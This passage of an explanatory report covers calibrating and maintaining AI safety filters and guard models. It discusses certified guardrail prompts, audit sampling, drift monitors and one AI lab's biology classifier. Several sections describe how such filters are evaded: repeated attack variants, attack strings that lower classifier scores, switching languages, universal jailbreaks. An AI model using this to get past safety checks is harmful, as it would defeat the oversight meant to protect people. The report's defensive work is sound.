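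In the example, no single threshold limits misses to 10% and false positives to 0.1%. An operator who needs both can allow requests that score below 0.60 to limit misses, block those that score above 0.9 to limit false positives, and send the rest to review. Between 1% and 5% of traffic would then go to review, so the reviewer would have to be another model. Cut-offs written into a rubric, such as FlexGuard's, need the same kind of test before an operator relies on them.

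### Certifying a prompt instead of a threshold

Some guard models have no score to set a threshold on. An operator can turn a general language model into a guardrail by prompting it to answer "block" or "allow", and many providers don't reveal the probabilities behind the answer. The operator can then change only the prompt. *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) applies risk control to the choice of prompt. Among the prompts whose miss rate can be certified to be below a chosen limit, the method selects the one that passes the most harmless inputs.

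The simpler method, CPS, uses a language model to write 20 prompts from training data, then tests them all on held-out attacks with a Bonferroni correction. It keeps the certified prompt that lets through the most harmless inputs. If none is certified, it returns no prompt.

Their other method, CRISP, uses the test results to write better prompts. In each of up to 20 rounds, a language model rewrites the best certified prompt so that it blocks fewer harmless inputs, and the least risky uncertified prompt so that it misses fewer attacks. The examples for these rewrites come only from the training data.

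Repeated testing on the same held-out attacks would undermine the guarantee, because the search could overfit to them. CRISP therefore restricts the information the search receives. It first calculates an upper bound on the miss rate from the training data and rejects the prompt if that bound is above the limit. Otherwise, it calculates the same bound on the held-out attacks. If the training bound is higher, CRISP returns only that bound. If not, it returns a rounded figure and counts the disagreement against a budget. The search stops when the budget runs out.

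Jawad and colleagues set the failure level δ at 10% and tested limits of 10%, 20% and 30% on missed attacks. BIPIA, the larger of their two prompt-injection datasets, contains outside documents, some with a hidden instruction. Results on its test set were:

| Guardrail | Limit on misses | Attacks missed | Harmless documents passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini with CPS | 10% | 6% | 84% |
| GPT-4o-mini with CRISP | 10% | 2% | 58% |
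| GPT-4o-mini with CPS | 20% | 12% | 86% |
| GPT-4o-mini with CRISP | 20% | 11% | 86% |
| GPT-5.4-mini with CRISP | 10% | 1% | 78% |
| GPT-5.4-mini with CRISP | 20% | 14% | 85% |
| PIGuard, a trained classifier | None | 15% | 86% |

Every certified prompt stayed within its limit on the test data. CRISP's main advantage was that it found a certifiable prompt in all 12 prompt-injection settings, while CPS did so in eight of them. Where both succeeded, CRISP wasn't always better. At the 10% limit with GPT-4o-mini, it blocked 42% of the harmless documents, compared with 16% for CPS.

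Small samples explain some of the failures. The other prompt-injection dataset had only 149 held-out attacks, so to certify a 10% limit with 20 candidates, CPS could accept a prompt only if it missed at most five attacks (3.4%).

The guarantee held when Jawad and colleagues split BIPIA at random 50 times and reran CRISP with GPT-4o-mini. With the miss rate limited to 20%, CRISP certified a prompt in 49 of the 50 runs, and all 49 met the limit on the test data, although the guarantee allows about 10% to fail. The average miss rate was 9%, less than half the limit, so a less cautious procedure could probably have passed more harmless documents.

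These limits are loose compared with what a large application needs. A filter that blocks 14% of harmless inputs would block 1.4 million of every 10 million harmless requests. CRISP doesn't limit that error, and certifying limits on both kinds of error at once remains an open problem for this method. The certificate also no longer holds if the mix of attacks, the users or the underlying model changes, so an operator who rents the model would have to certify again after every update.

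The certificate also doesn't cover an attacker who keeps trying. In a separate test, Jawad and colleagues allowed up to 100 variants of each attack and counted a miss if any variant got through. The CRISP prompt certified at 10% missed at most 7% of attacks, while prompts from two ordinary optimizers missed about 80%. This result is encouraging, but the test used only 30 attacks, and this prompt also blocked 42% of harmless documents.

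### How many examples a guarantee needs

Suppose a filter flags none of n harmless requests in a test. If its true false positive rate is r, the chance of that result is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−rn) when r is small. This chance falls to 5% when rn is about 3, so the operator can say with 95% confidence that the false positive rate is below about 3/n. To certify a rate of 0.05%, the operator needs about 6,000 harmless requests with no false flags. Tong and colleagues' exact formula for the smallest usable sample, log δ / log(1 − α), gives 5,990 when α = 0.0005 and δ = 0.05.

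A filter that wrongly flags 0.02% of harmless requests, well within the limit, would still fail this test about 70% of the time by flagging at least one of the 6,000 requests. A larger sample lets the operator tolerate some false flags.

| False flags in the sample | Harmless requests needed to certify 0.05% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6,000 |
| 1 | 9,500 |
| 5 | 21,000 |
| 10 | 34,000 |

With 34,000 requests and up to ten false flags allowed, the same filter would pass about 92% of the time.

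The calculation also shows that a very strict threshold depends on very few requests. If an operator sets the threshold so that the filter flags 0.1% of 10,000 harmless requests, only about ten requests determine where the threshold falls. The true false-positive rate could easily be from 0.05% to 0.18%, or 5,000 to 18,000 false flags a day at 10 million requests a day. To be 95% sure of staying below 0.1%, the operator would have to choose a threshold that flags no more than four of the 10,000.

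Harmless requests are easy to collect because nearly all traffic is harmless. To measure the false positive rate, the operator has to label only the requests that the filter flags, since the others can't be false positives. Certifying a miss rate is much harder. Certifying a miss rate of at most 1% requires about 300 harmful requests with no misses. If 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, someone would have to label about 3 million random requests to find that many. Operators instead use attacks written by testers or language models, so the guarantee applies only to similar attacks, which may not resemble the ones that real users send.

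The numbers also depend on the requests being independent. If 60 people each sent 100 of the 6,000 requests, the sample is a weaker guide to the next user's requests than if 6,000 different people had sent one each.

### Separate thresholds for categories, languages and users

A filter that checks several kinds of harm usually needs several thresholds. *PGuard* (2026), from Alibaba, describes a guardrail that reads the protected model's internal activations and scores 29 categories of harm. Each category has separate thresholds for prompts and answers, and for text alone and text with images, which makes 116 in total. In one version, the thresholds for three kinds of unqualified advice are:

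| Advice | Text prompt | Text answer | Prompt with image | Answer with image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | 0.39 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| Medical | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.98 |
| Legal | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.49 |

A score of 0.6 therefore flags a user's question about investments but not the model's answer. Other versions of PGuard have quite different thresholds for the same categories, so an operator can't reuse the thresholds when the underlying model changes. Many of the thresholds for images are exactly 0.10 and none is lower, which suggests that the developers didn't test lower values. A lower threshold might work better, or the developers may have had too few examples to tell.

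False positives add up across categories, as they do across detectors. If each of the 29 categories flags 0.05% of harmless requests, together they could flag up to 1.45%. It is simpler to set the category thresholds on one sample and then certify the complete filter on another. Certifying a total false positive rate of 0.05% this way takes about 6,000 harmless requests, while certifying each category at a twenty-ninth of that rate would take about 174,000. The operator still needs separate harmful examples for every category.

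The measured false positive rate depends just as much on where the harmless requests in the sample come from. *PGuard* reports that, at the same settings, an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard flagged 0.43% of prompts in Alpaca, a set of simple instructions, and 13% of prompts in WildChat, a set of real users' prompts. Some of the WildChat flags may be correct, since real users do send harmful requests, but an operator who had set the threshold on Alpaca would have expected far fewer flags on traffic like WildChat.

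A request's language can also change its score. API7's gateway has a detector that compares requests with a list of forbidden examples, and *Calibrate Semantic Screening Guardrails* reports the company's own small test of it in September 2026. With one OpenAI embedding model, which turns text into numbers for comparison, English attacks had a median similarity of 0.487 to the English examples. Chinese attacks had a median of 0.378, below the threshold of 0.43, so the filter missed more than half of them. Writing the examples in Chinese raised their median to 0.463. Two of the five embedding models scored the two languages nearly alike.

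API7 chose that threshold so that it would flag at most two of 40 harmless requests (5%). But with two false flags in a sample of 40, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 15%.

An acceptable overall false positive rate can hide a very high one for a small group. Suppose 2% of harmless requests come from security professionals like the network administrator, and the filter flags 2% of theirs but only 0.01% of everyone else's. The overall rate is 0.05%, so the filter passes its test even though it flags the professionals 200 times as often. A random sample of 6,000 requests would include only 120 of theirs, with two or three false flags among them. The operator needs a separate sample from the group to check it properly. Jawad and colleagues acknowledge that their overall pass rate may conceal such differences, which they didn't study.

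Separate thresholds for each language or group can even out false positives between them. But attackers can switch to a language with a more lenient threshold. A more lenient threshold for security professionals is safer if they have to pass an identity check first.

### From offline test to enforcement

Operators usually introduce a threshold in three steps: an offline test on labeled examples, a shadow deployment on live traffic, and then enforcement.

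Of the three, only the offline test has enough known attacks for the operator to count misses directly. It has to present text to the detector in the same way the live system will. API7's gateway scores each message of a conversation separately, so an operator who pastes a whole conversation into the test panel may get a score the gateway would never produce. The panel also can't confirm that the filter is active for a particular model or customer.

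Shadow deployment can reveal such mistakes, and it uses the application's own harmless requests instead of the benchmark's. At 10 million requests a day and a flag rate of 0.05%, one day gives about 5,000 flags, enough to measure the rate to within about 3% of its value. Reviewers can then label a random sample of 400 flags to estimate how many are correct, which takes about 13 hours at two minutes per flag. For the example detector with a threshold of 0.9, they would find that about 11% are correct, give or take 3 percentage points. A single day may still be unrepresentative, for instance if students use the application mostly on weekdays.

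During the shadow deployment, the operator should record the score of every request, including those the filter would allow. API7 points out that if the log holds only would-be blocks, it will be empty both when the threshold is just above all the scores and when the filter never ran. With all the scores, the operator can also work out how many requests any other threshold would have flagged, without repeating the deployment.

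If the operator changes the threshold because of the shadow results, the certificate from the offline test may no longer apply. A stricter threshold can't increase misses, so a limit on misses still holds. A more permissive threshold needs a new test, preferably on attacks the operator hasn't used before.

Enforcement can begin with a small share of users, which limits the damage from a bad threshold. If the filter wrongly blocks 0.05% of 10 million harmless requests a day, enforcing it for 1% of the traffic affects about 50 requests a day instead of 5,000. Limited enforcement also gives the operator the first evidence of how people respond to being blocked, which a shadow deployment can't provide because users never see its decisions.

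## What feedback reveals and what it hides

Once a filter is live, the operator can correct it using people's reactions to its decisions. But every source of feedback reveals only some of the filter's mistakes.

### Five sources of feedback

The delays in this table are rough and vary between applications.

| Source | Mistakes it can show | Usual delay | Who can influence it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals and complaints | Harmless requests that the filter visibly blocked | Minutes to weeks | Any user, including an attacker who claims to be honest |
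| User ratings | Mostly unhelpful answers, including needless refusals | Seconds | Any user |
| Reviewer verdicts | Both kinds, among the requests that reviewers receive | Minutes to days | Reviewers and whoever writes their instructions |
| Abuse investigations | Harmful requests that the filter allowed | Weeks to months | Investigators, victims and informants |
| Red-team findings | Attacks that the testers thought of trying | Before launch, then whenever testing resumes | Testers and whoever sets their targets and rewards |

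Appeals take little work to collect because users find the mistakes themselves. Anthropic asks Claude Fable 5 users to report wrongly blocked requests through a "Send feedback" option, and says these reports help it narrow the safeguards. Someone still has to check each appeal, since a network administrator and an intruder could write the same one.

Users can also complain only about decisions they notice. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 launched with hidden safeguards that weakened some answers about AI development, and that Anthropic agreed to make them visible after protests. Fallback may also reduce complaints, because a user who gets a good answer from the weaker model has less reason to object. An operator who replaces refusals with fallback could therefore receive fewer complaints even if the filter makes just as many mistakes.

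User ratings are a poor guide to harm that the filter missed, because a user who asks for malware and gets it may well rate the answer highly.

Harm that a filter misses usually goes unnoticed unless somebody looks for it. In 2025, Anthropic described paying outsiders who report universal jailbreaks, methods that get past its safeguards on many prohibited questions. It also hired companies to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and leaked credentials. This work can reveal a weakness, but it doesn't show how many requests have exploited it.

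### Selective labels

A bank that refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it. *Strategic Apple Tasting* (Harris et al., 2023) studies such decisions in lending and hiring, where applicants may also change their applications to get a better result.

Filters also have this problem, known as selective labels, because their own decisions determine which outcomes the operator observes. If the filter blocks the administrator, the operator can't observe whether the administrator would have used the answer only on the office network. If it allows an intruder's request, the operator learns of the harm only if somebody traces the break-in back to the conversation.

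The operator has one advantage over the bank. If the log contains the text of a blocked request, a reviewer can read it later and judge whether it breaks the policy. But the text alone isn't enough to judge cases where the harm depends on who is asking.

Wrongly blocked requests are also discovered much more often than missed harmful ones, because a blocked user may complain, while a user whose harmful request succeeded has good reason to keep quiet. The hypothetical detector from the comparison of thresholds receives 1,000 harmful requests a day. Suppose 2% of wrongly blocked requests lead to a complaint and 1 in 1,000 misses is ever discovered.

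| Threshold | Complaints a day | Misses a day | Misses a day that come to light | Expected cost a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 400 | 200 | 0.2 | 399,980 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 400 | 0.4 | 450,000 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 700 | 0.7 | 705,000 |

An operator who learned only from complaints would keep raising the threshold. Raising it from 0.8 to 0.99 would cut complaints by more than 97%, and the operator would hear of only one extra miss every two days, but the expected cost would rise by 76%.

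An operator who knew both reporting rates could correct this bias by weighting the reports. Each complaint represents 50 false positives that cost 10 each, or 500 in total. Each discovered miss represents 1,000 misses that cost 1,000 each, or 1 million in total, so it should count as much as 2,000 complaints. But operators rarely know these rates, which also differ between groups of users. For example, a student may be less likely to complain than a security firm with a contract.

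Learning only from successful attacks has the opposite effect. For example, Anthropic's fix for the weakness Amazon found in Fable 5 also flagged more harmless coding requests.

### Training on past verdicts

In the first worked example, the filter flagged 10,949 requests a day, of which 950 were harmful, and missed another 50 harmful requests. If the operator labeled every flagged request harmful and every allowed request harmless, a new classifier that learned these labels perfectly would repeat all 9,999 false positives and all 50 misses. It would appear to make no mistakes if the operator tested it against the same labels.

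A perfect classifier would do badly on that test. It would flag only the 1,000 harmful requests, and just 950 of those are among the 10,949 that the old filter labeled harmful. The operator would conclude that the classifier missed 91% of the harmful requests, and would count the 50 that the old filter missed as false positives.

Human review of the flags solves only part of this problem. If reviewers correct the 9,999 wrong labels, the next classifier can learn to allow requests like the administrator's. But the 50 missed attacks are still labeled harmless, so training on them makes the classifier more likely to allow similar attacks. Reviewers who see the filter's score may also defer to it and repeat its mistakes. The operator can reduce that risk by hiding the score until reviewers have decided.

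### Apple tasting

*Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 1992) described a model of learning from one-sided feedback. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) explains the name with the example of a packaging plant where a learner has to recognize rotten apples by sight. The learner can find out whether an apple is rotten only by tasting it, but a good apple can't be sold once it has been tasted. If the learner packs the apple untasted, it doesn't find out whether that was a mistake.

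If reviewers check every flagged request, flagging a request corresponds to tasting an apple, because the operator learns the labels of only the flagged requests. If the operator instead relies on reports of actual harm, allowing a request corresponds to tasting, because a blocked request can't lead to any harm to report.

*Apple Tasting Revisited* describes the resulting trade-off between accuracy now and information for later. A learner who tastes only apples that look bad will never discover a kind of rot that doesn't show on the skin, so it can be worth tasting some apples that are probably good.

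Suppose a new kind of request appears 10,000 times a day. The operator thinks there is a 95% chance that all of them are harmless and a 5% chance that 1% are harmful, so each request has a 0.05% chance of being harmful. With the earlier costs, a perfect review costs 1 and prevents an expected loss of 0.5, so a policy based on those costs would allow all of these requests.

That policy treats each request separately and doesn't account for what a review could reveal about later ones. Reviewing 500 requests costs 500 and prevents an expected loss of 250, for a net cost of 250. If 1% of the requests are harmful, the sample has a 99% chance of including at least one of them. The operator could then start reviewing all requests of this kind, which would save 90,000 a day. There is only a 5% chance that the requests are dangerous, so the expected saving is about 4,500 a day, far more than the net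 cost of the sample.

One-sided feedback can be expensive even for a learner that explores well. Helmbold, Littlestone and Long (2000), in *Apple Tasting*, proved a lower bound on the number of mistakes. Suppose that, with full feedback, every deterministic learner can be forced to make at least M₊ false positives or at least M₋ misses. With feedback only on flagged items, any learner, including one that makes random choices, can then be forced to make at least this many mistakes on average over T items:

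½ × min(½√(T × M₋), M₊)

If T is 10 million, M₋ is 10 and M₊ is at least 5,000, the bound is 2,500 mistakes. This is a worst case, in which an adversary chooses the items.

The general algorithms for this problem long relied on random choices. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024) proves that randomness isn't necessary for any class of rules that can be learned with full feedback in the easiest standard setting, where some rule in the class labels every item correctly. No rule based on text alone can label every item correctly if the administrator and the intruder send the same sentence. Random selection also lets an operator estimate how much harm the filter misses.

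### Random audits

In a random audit, reviewers check a random sample of the requests that the filter allowed. Suppose a filter allows 10 million requests and the operator audits 0.1% of them, or 10,000. If reviewers find two harmful requests in the sample, the operator estimates that the filter missed 2,000 in total, because each audited request represents 1,000 allowed ones.

The estimate is imprecise because the audit found only two harmful requests. An audit could plausibly find two if the average number found in such audits were anywhere between 0.24 and 7.2. Multiplying those limits by 1,000 gives a 95% interval of roughly 240 to 7,200 for the total. To estimate the total to within about 20%, the operator would need to find about 100 harmful requests, which would mean auditing around 500,000 requests. Even the audit of 10,000 takes 333 hours at two minutes a request.

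An imprecise estimate can still reveal a serious problem. The filter in the first worked example was supposed to miss only 50 harmful requests a day. If it did, only about one in 800 audits of this size would find two or more, so finding two would be strong evidence that the filter misses far more than 50. Finding none would be less informative, because the operator could be 95% confident only that the filter had missed fewer than about 3,000.

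Reviewers' false positives can ruin the estimate. If they wrongly label 0.1% of harmless requests as harmful, they will add about ten false discoveries to the two real ones, raising the estimate to 12,000. A second reviewer should therefore check every request labeled harmful, which takes little time because there are so few.

The operator can also audit suspicious requests more often and then correct for their greater chance of selection. If πᵢ is the chance of selecting request i, the estimate is the following sum over the harmful requests found:

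estimated total = Σ 1/πᵢ

Suppose an operator allows 10 million requests, of which 100,000 score close to the threshold. The operator audits 5% of those and 0.05% of the rest, or 9,950 requests in total. Reviewers find 80 harmful requests near the threshold and none elsewhere. Each harmful request found represents 20 because the operator audited one in 20 requests near the threshold. The estimate is therefore 1,600 misses, with an interval of about 1,300 to 2,000 for the group near the threshold. If the operator ignored the different audit rates and applied the overall rate of 80 in 9,950 to all 10 million requests, the estimate would be about 80,000.

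This audit gives a much better estimate near the threshold but provides little information about attacks disguised well enough to score very low. Even if it finds no such attacks among the 4,950 low-scoring requests it checks, about 6,000 could still exist. A different kind of detector could help choose which low-scoring requests to audit. The weights work only if the operator gives every request some chance of selection and records that chance.

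The same weights are useful when the audited requests become training data. Without them, the classifier will learn from a sample with far too many requests near the threshold.

### Letting blocked requests through

Auditing allowed requests adds no risk, because the filter has already let them through. An operator could learn more about blocked requests by allowing a random share of them and observing what users do next, but some of those users would be attackers.

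At a threshold of 0.8, the example detector blocks 800 harmful and about 20,000 harmless requests a day. Releasing 1% of them would let through eight harmful and 200 harmless ones. With the earlier costs, that adds 8,000 in harm and saves 2,000 in wrongful blocks. The information from these releases might be worth a net loss of 6,000 a day. If a miss costs 1 million, the added harm is 8 million a day, and the people at risk haven't agreed to take part in the experiment.

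Random release also lets attackers succeed by repeating a request. An attacker who sends the same request 100 times has a 63% chance that the filter releases it at least once. If the operator instead decides once per account whether to release requests, an attacker can open more accounts.

For dangerous categories, the operator can get much of the same information without releasing anything. Reviewers can read a random sample of blocked requests. The protected model can also write answers that users never receive, for reviewers or another classifier to judge whether they would have been harmful. The operator must protect these stored answers, since some may contain dangerous instructions. Red-teamers can also supply attacks known to be harmful.

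Another option is to give vetted users fewer restrictions. In 2025, Anthropic exempted some users from its classifiers after checking their organizations' legitimacy, security practices and compliance with its policies. Requests from these users can show what legitimate expert work looks like, but they reveal little about how attackers behave.

### Claude Fable 5's biology filter

The block on almost all biology queries dates from Fable 5's release on June 9, 2026. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the model's safeguards as conservatively tuned. Across all topics, they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, and Opus 4.8 answered the flagged requests. Anthropic later explained that waiting for more precise safeguards would have delayed the model's general release by weeks or months. It accepted many false positives in biology because a single case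 of misuse could be catastrophic.

Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that on the day after Fable's launch, the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to a weaker model. By the time the article appeared, Fable answered it normally. In Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, an anonymous biologist complained that the safeguards blocked questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework. These accounts point to false positives, but they can't show how common they were or whether the filter missed any harmful requests.

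Anthropic rolled out the new biology classifier to its own apps and developer platform on August 6, with other cloud services to follow. It expected far fewer everyday questions, such as how to interpret lab results, to fall back to a weaker model. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, which by then was Opus 5.

It is unclear how much the complaints influenced this change. Anthropic invited users to keep sending feedback, but it didn't say how many reports it had received or whether it had used them as training data. It had already promised at launch to reduce false positives.

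In August, Anthropic reported an 85% drop in all biology-related fallbacks, but in September, its *Made with Fable 5.1* applied that figure only to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The two claims agree only if such requests caused nearly all the fallbacks. If they had caused 700 of 1,000 and the other 300 hadn't changed, cutting those 700 by 85% would leave 405 fallbacks in total, a reduction of about 60%. Neither announcement gives the share of harmless biology questions that still trigger the filter.

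The figures also depend on what Anthropic counts as a mistake. It defines a false positive as a flag on content outside the classifier's intended scope, and that scope includes dual-use research. A vaccine researcher may have a legitimate need to grow a dangerous pathogen, but a flag on their request would not count as a false positive. Making the classifier more accurate won't help such researchers, however many of them appeal, unless Anthropic changes the policy.

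Anthropic offers these users vetted access. By September, it had enrolled the first participants in its Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives approved professionals access to the more permissive Mythos 5.1. By November, researchers could apply for access to its successor, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the generally available version still had strong biology safeguards. OpenAI has a similar program for selected institutions and acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers.

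A policy change can also make a filter seem more accurate. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic said users of its coding tool could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. Part of that drop came from letting the model search for software vulnerabilities, which the earlier safeguards had restricted.

The September announcement, like the August one, gives no figure for the harm that the new biology classifier misses. For cybersecurity, it reports that Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak after its own tests and those of outside organizations, which is useful evidence about the worst failures but not a miss rate. To show how the biology update affected safety, Anthropic would have to run the old and new classifiers on the same harmful requests and publish both results. If the share caught had fallen from 99% to 98%, the number of misses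 would have doubled without changing the reported 85% reduction in fallbacks on harmless questions.

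## Updating thresholds and classifiers after deployment

To keep a filter up to date, an operator has to detect changes and decide how to correct for them. Software can often detect a change from the scores alone, but the scores are rarely enough to determine the right correction.

Drift is a change over time in the requests or in how scores relate to harm, and the right response depends on its cause. For example, the share of requests that score above 0.8 might double overnight. If attackers have discovered the application, the operator may need a lower threshold, because a high score is now stronger evidence of harm. If a security firm has signed up, its staff may need a higher threshold. If a software update has started cutting off the ends of prompts, the operator needs to fix that bug instead of changing the threshold. Harm can also increase while the scores look normal, for instance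 if attackers learn to word their requests so that they score 0.1.

### Detecting drift from scores

Leong tested a monitor that stores the scores of some normal traffic and compares them with the most recent 100 or 200 scores. For every possible score, it measures the gap between the share of stored scores below that value and the share of recent scores below it. If 95% of the stored scores are below 0.2 but only 60% of the recent ones are, the gap at 0.2 is 35 percentage points. The monitor raises an alarm when the largest gap passes a limit, which Leong set by running the monitor on 50 streams of normal prompts.

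Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from one of five other collections: paraphrases of harmful prompts, prompts rewritten in Singlish, long prompts with a harmful passage inside, publicly known jailbreaks, and prompts with an attack string attached. Leong ran the monitor on the scores of four classifiers, with two window sizes and 20 random seeds, for a total of 800 runs.

The monitor raised an alarm in every run. Leong counted 694 of the alarms (86.8%) as validated detections because they came after the change and the monitor raised none on a matching stream with no change. With a window of 100, the alarm came an average of 39.7 requests after the change. The delay depended on the classifier and the kind of change. For paraphrases, it was 28 requests with a small classifier based on DeBERTa and 86 with ShieldGemma. For attack strings, it was 37 with the DeBERTa classifier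 and 28 with ShieldGemma.

These results show that the monitor can detect a large, constructed change in scores, but not that it can detect a loss of accuracy. The streams switched from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, so a classifier that scored every prompt correctly would also have set off the alarm. In one collection, Leong's program cut long prompts short, and for 200 of the 300 examples the classifiers received only harmless text. The monitor still raised alarms, after 25 to 47 requests on average.

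Real changes are usually much smaller. In the example application, 1 request in 10,000 is harmful. If attacks became ten times as common, a window of 100 requests would contain an average of 0.1 attacks. In Leong's simulations, the monitor detected the change in 80% of runs only when at least 20% of the traffic had changed. CUSUM, the running total described earlier for conversations, reached the same detection rate when 4% had changed, but took about 930 requests. Even 4% of the example application's traffic is 400,000 requests a day, or 400 times its usual number of attacks.

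The monitor also raised false alarms on 2% to 9.5% of unchanged 500-prompt streams, depending on the classifier. An application with 10 million requests a day receives 20,000 such streams, so the same settings could produce 400 to 1,900 false alarms a day. Larger windows and a limit set on much longer streams would reduce that number.

The threshold also has to suit the application's mix of requests. When Leong added code, creative writing and other conversations to the harmless traffic, DeBERTa's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the threshold on a sample of the mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%. For CUSUM, one run on mixed traffic gave false alarms in every stream and another in only 6.6% of streams, and Leong could not reconcile the two results.

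A monitor that tracks only one classifier's scores is weakest against attacks designed for that classifier. Leong used 22 prompts with attack strings that had lowered DeBERTa's scores enough for the prompts to look safe, and a monitor tracking those scores missed the change in 38 of 40 runs. Comparing two classifiers' scores can help. In another test, DeBERTa scored 49 attacked prompts as safe, but 37 of those scores were unusually far from Llama Guard's.

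### Correcting without new labels

Leong's system is designed to correct the classifier's decisions after an alarm without new labels. It accepts a decision only when the classifier's confidence passes a cut-off, which is calculated from old labeled examples. To make the correction, the system gives more weight to the old examples that most resemble the new traffic, then recalculates the cut-off. The target is 90% coverage, meaning that the set of labels the system treats as plausible should include the true label 90% of the time.

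The correction had almost no effect for three of the four classifiers, and it produced no error message. It used a small model to estimate how closely each old example resembled the new traffic. The classifiers' internal representations were so detailed that this model could separate old examples from new ones perfectly, and it therefore gave every old example the same minimum weight. Compressing the representations to 32 numbers raised coverage on the public jailbreaks from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. Leong didn't test compression on the other kinds of change.

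Weighting the old examples also couldn't have worked in this test, because they were all harmless and the new ones were all labeled "harmful". No weighting of harmless examples can show how a classifier scores harmful ones. An alarm is therefore a better reason to label a fresh sample of requests than to trigger an automatic correction.

### Three ways to move a threshold

The simplest automatic rule is a rolling percentile, which keeps the threshold at a fixed rank among recent scores. A filter that blocks the top 0.1% of the last 100,000 requests blocks 100 of them, however many are attacks. If the 100,000 requests include only 10 attacks, at least 90 of the blocked requests are harmless. If they include 500, at least 400 attacks get through, even if the detector scores every attack above every harmless request.

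A percentile threshold is still useful when the scores change but the traffic doesn't. If a vendor replaces the detector and every score falls by 0.2, a fixed threshold of 0.8 will block far fewer requests than before, while a percentile threshold will block about the same number. A percentile threshold also suits a review queue, because it sends reviewers the same amount of work every day.

A second kind of rule tracks errors. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, developed it for forecasts that give a range, such as tomorrow's volatility of a stock. If the true value falls outside the range, the method makes the next range wider. If it falls inside, the next range is slightly narrower. A later method, which *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* (2023) introduces, moves the cut-off on the score scale directly. *Error-quantified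 Conformal Inference for Time Series* (2025) writes out the update, and a filter can use the same form with threshold t:

t ← t + η(flagged − α)

The operator applies this update only to requests that somebody has labeled harmless. "Flagged" is 1 if the filter flagged the request and 0 if it didn't, α is the target false positive rate, and η is the step size.

Suppose η is 0.01, α is 0.001 and the threshold is 0.8. One false flag raises the threshold by 0.00999, to 0.80999. Each harmless request that passes lowers it by 0.00001, so 999 of them return it to 0.8. The threshold stays level on average only if 1 harmless request in 1,000 is flagged.

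The long-run guarantee follows from adding up the updates. After N labeled requests with F false flags, the threshold has moved by η(F − αN). If scores run from 0 to 1, the threshold can't go far outside that range, because above 1 the filter flags nothing and the threshold falls, while at 0 it flags everything and the threshold rises. The total movement is therefore at most 1 + η, which gives:

|F/N − α| ≤ (1 + η) / (ηN)

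With the numbers above, the count of false flags is always within 101 of the target. After a million labeled requests, the false positive rate is therefore between 0.09% and 0.11%. After 10,000, it could still be as high as 1.1%.

Gibbs and Candès prove a similar bound for forecasts, and it holds however the data change. On stock prices, their method stayed close to its 90% target, while a fixed version drifted far from it, for example on Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. They chose to present four stocks because the fixed version had clearly failed on them, but their method also did well on the other eight they examined. They have stronger results that cover individual moments as well as long-run averages, but much of that theory assumes the forecasting model stays fixed. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) calls such assumptions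 "clearly problematic", because a model should be refitted to recent data when conditions change.

The step size η involves a trade-off between stability and speed. If η is 0.1, a single false flag moves the threshold from 0.8 to almost 0.9. If it is 0.0001, the same move takes about 1,000 more false flags than the target allows. *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (2026) describes both problems in forecasting, where fast settings tend to oscillate and slow ones can leave the error rate too high for long periods. *Conformal PID Control* adds a component that responds to the accumulated error and another that forecasts the scores. The forecasts could help with predictable changes, such as the difference between weekdays and weekends.

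Errors are harder to measure for a filter than for a stock forecast, where the true value is known the next day. Suppose the operator learns of a false flag only when the user complains, and 2% of wrongly flagged users complain. The rule keeps lowering the threshold until complaints equal 0.1% of harmless requests, when the true false positive rate is about 5%. For the example detector, that means a threshold of 0.5 and half a million wrongly blocked requests a day. To avoid this, reviewers would have to label a random sample of the flags, and the operator would have to weight those labels as in a random audit.

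The rule also doesn't control misses. Suppose a new coding tool causes harmless requests to get higher risk scores, and the rule raises the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 in response. If attacks score as they did before, the example detector now misses 400 a day instead of 200. The operator could add a second rule that lowers the threshold after each miss, but labeled misses are rare, and the two rules would move the threshold in opposite directions if the detector can't meet both targets.

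The third method is a bandit, an algorithm that tries several options, observes a reward for each and gradually chooses the best one more often. Here the options would be thresholds, and the reward could be the negative of the costs used earlier. Unlike the other two rules, a bandit can weigh misses against false positives. But it has to keep trying options that look worse, because its estimates of their rewards may be wrong. Trying a threshold of 0.5 on 1% of the example traffic would add about 46,000 to the daily cost.

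The bandit would also learn slowly. Suppose it tries thresholds of 0.8 and 0.9 on 1% of the traffic each. Each group contains about ten attacks a day, and the expected daily costs are about 4,000 and 4,500. A single extra miss adds 1,000 to a day's cost, so it would take roughly three months to determine with reasonable confidence which threshold has the lower expected cost, even if every miss were discovered immediately.

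Most of a bandit's exploration is unnecessary for setting thresholds. An operator who has logged every request's score and labeled a weighted sample can estimate how any threshold would have performed on those requests. A bandit makes more sense when the result depends on how users react, such as when the system chooses between a refusal, a clarifying question and an answer from a weaker model.

### Retraining on new attacks

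*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that a version of Llama Guard detected only 50%, 20% and 12% of harmful requests disguised in three different ways. If such attacks score no higher than harmless requests, the operator has to retrain the classifier.

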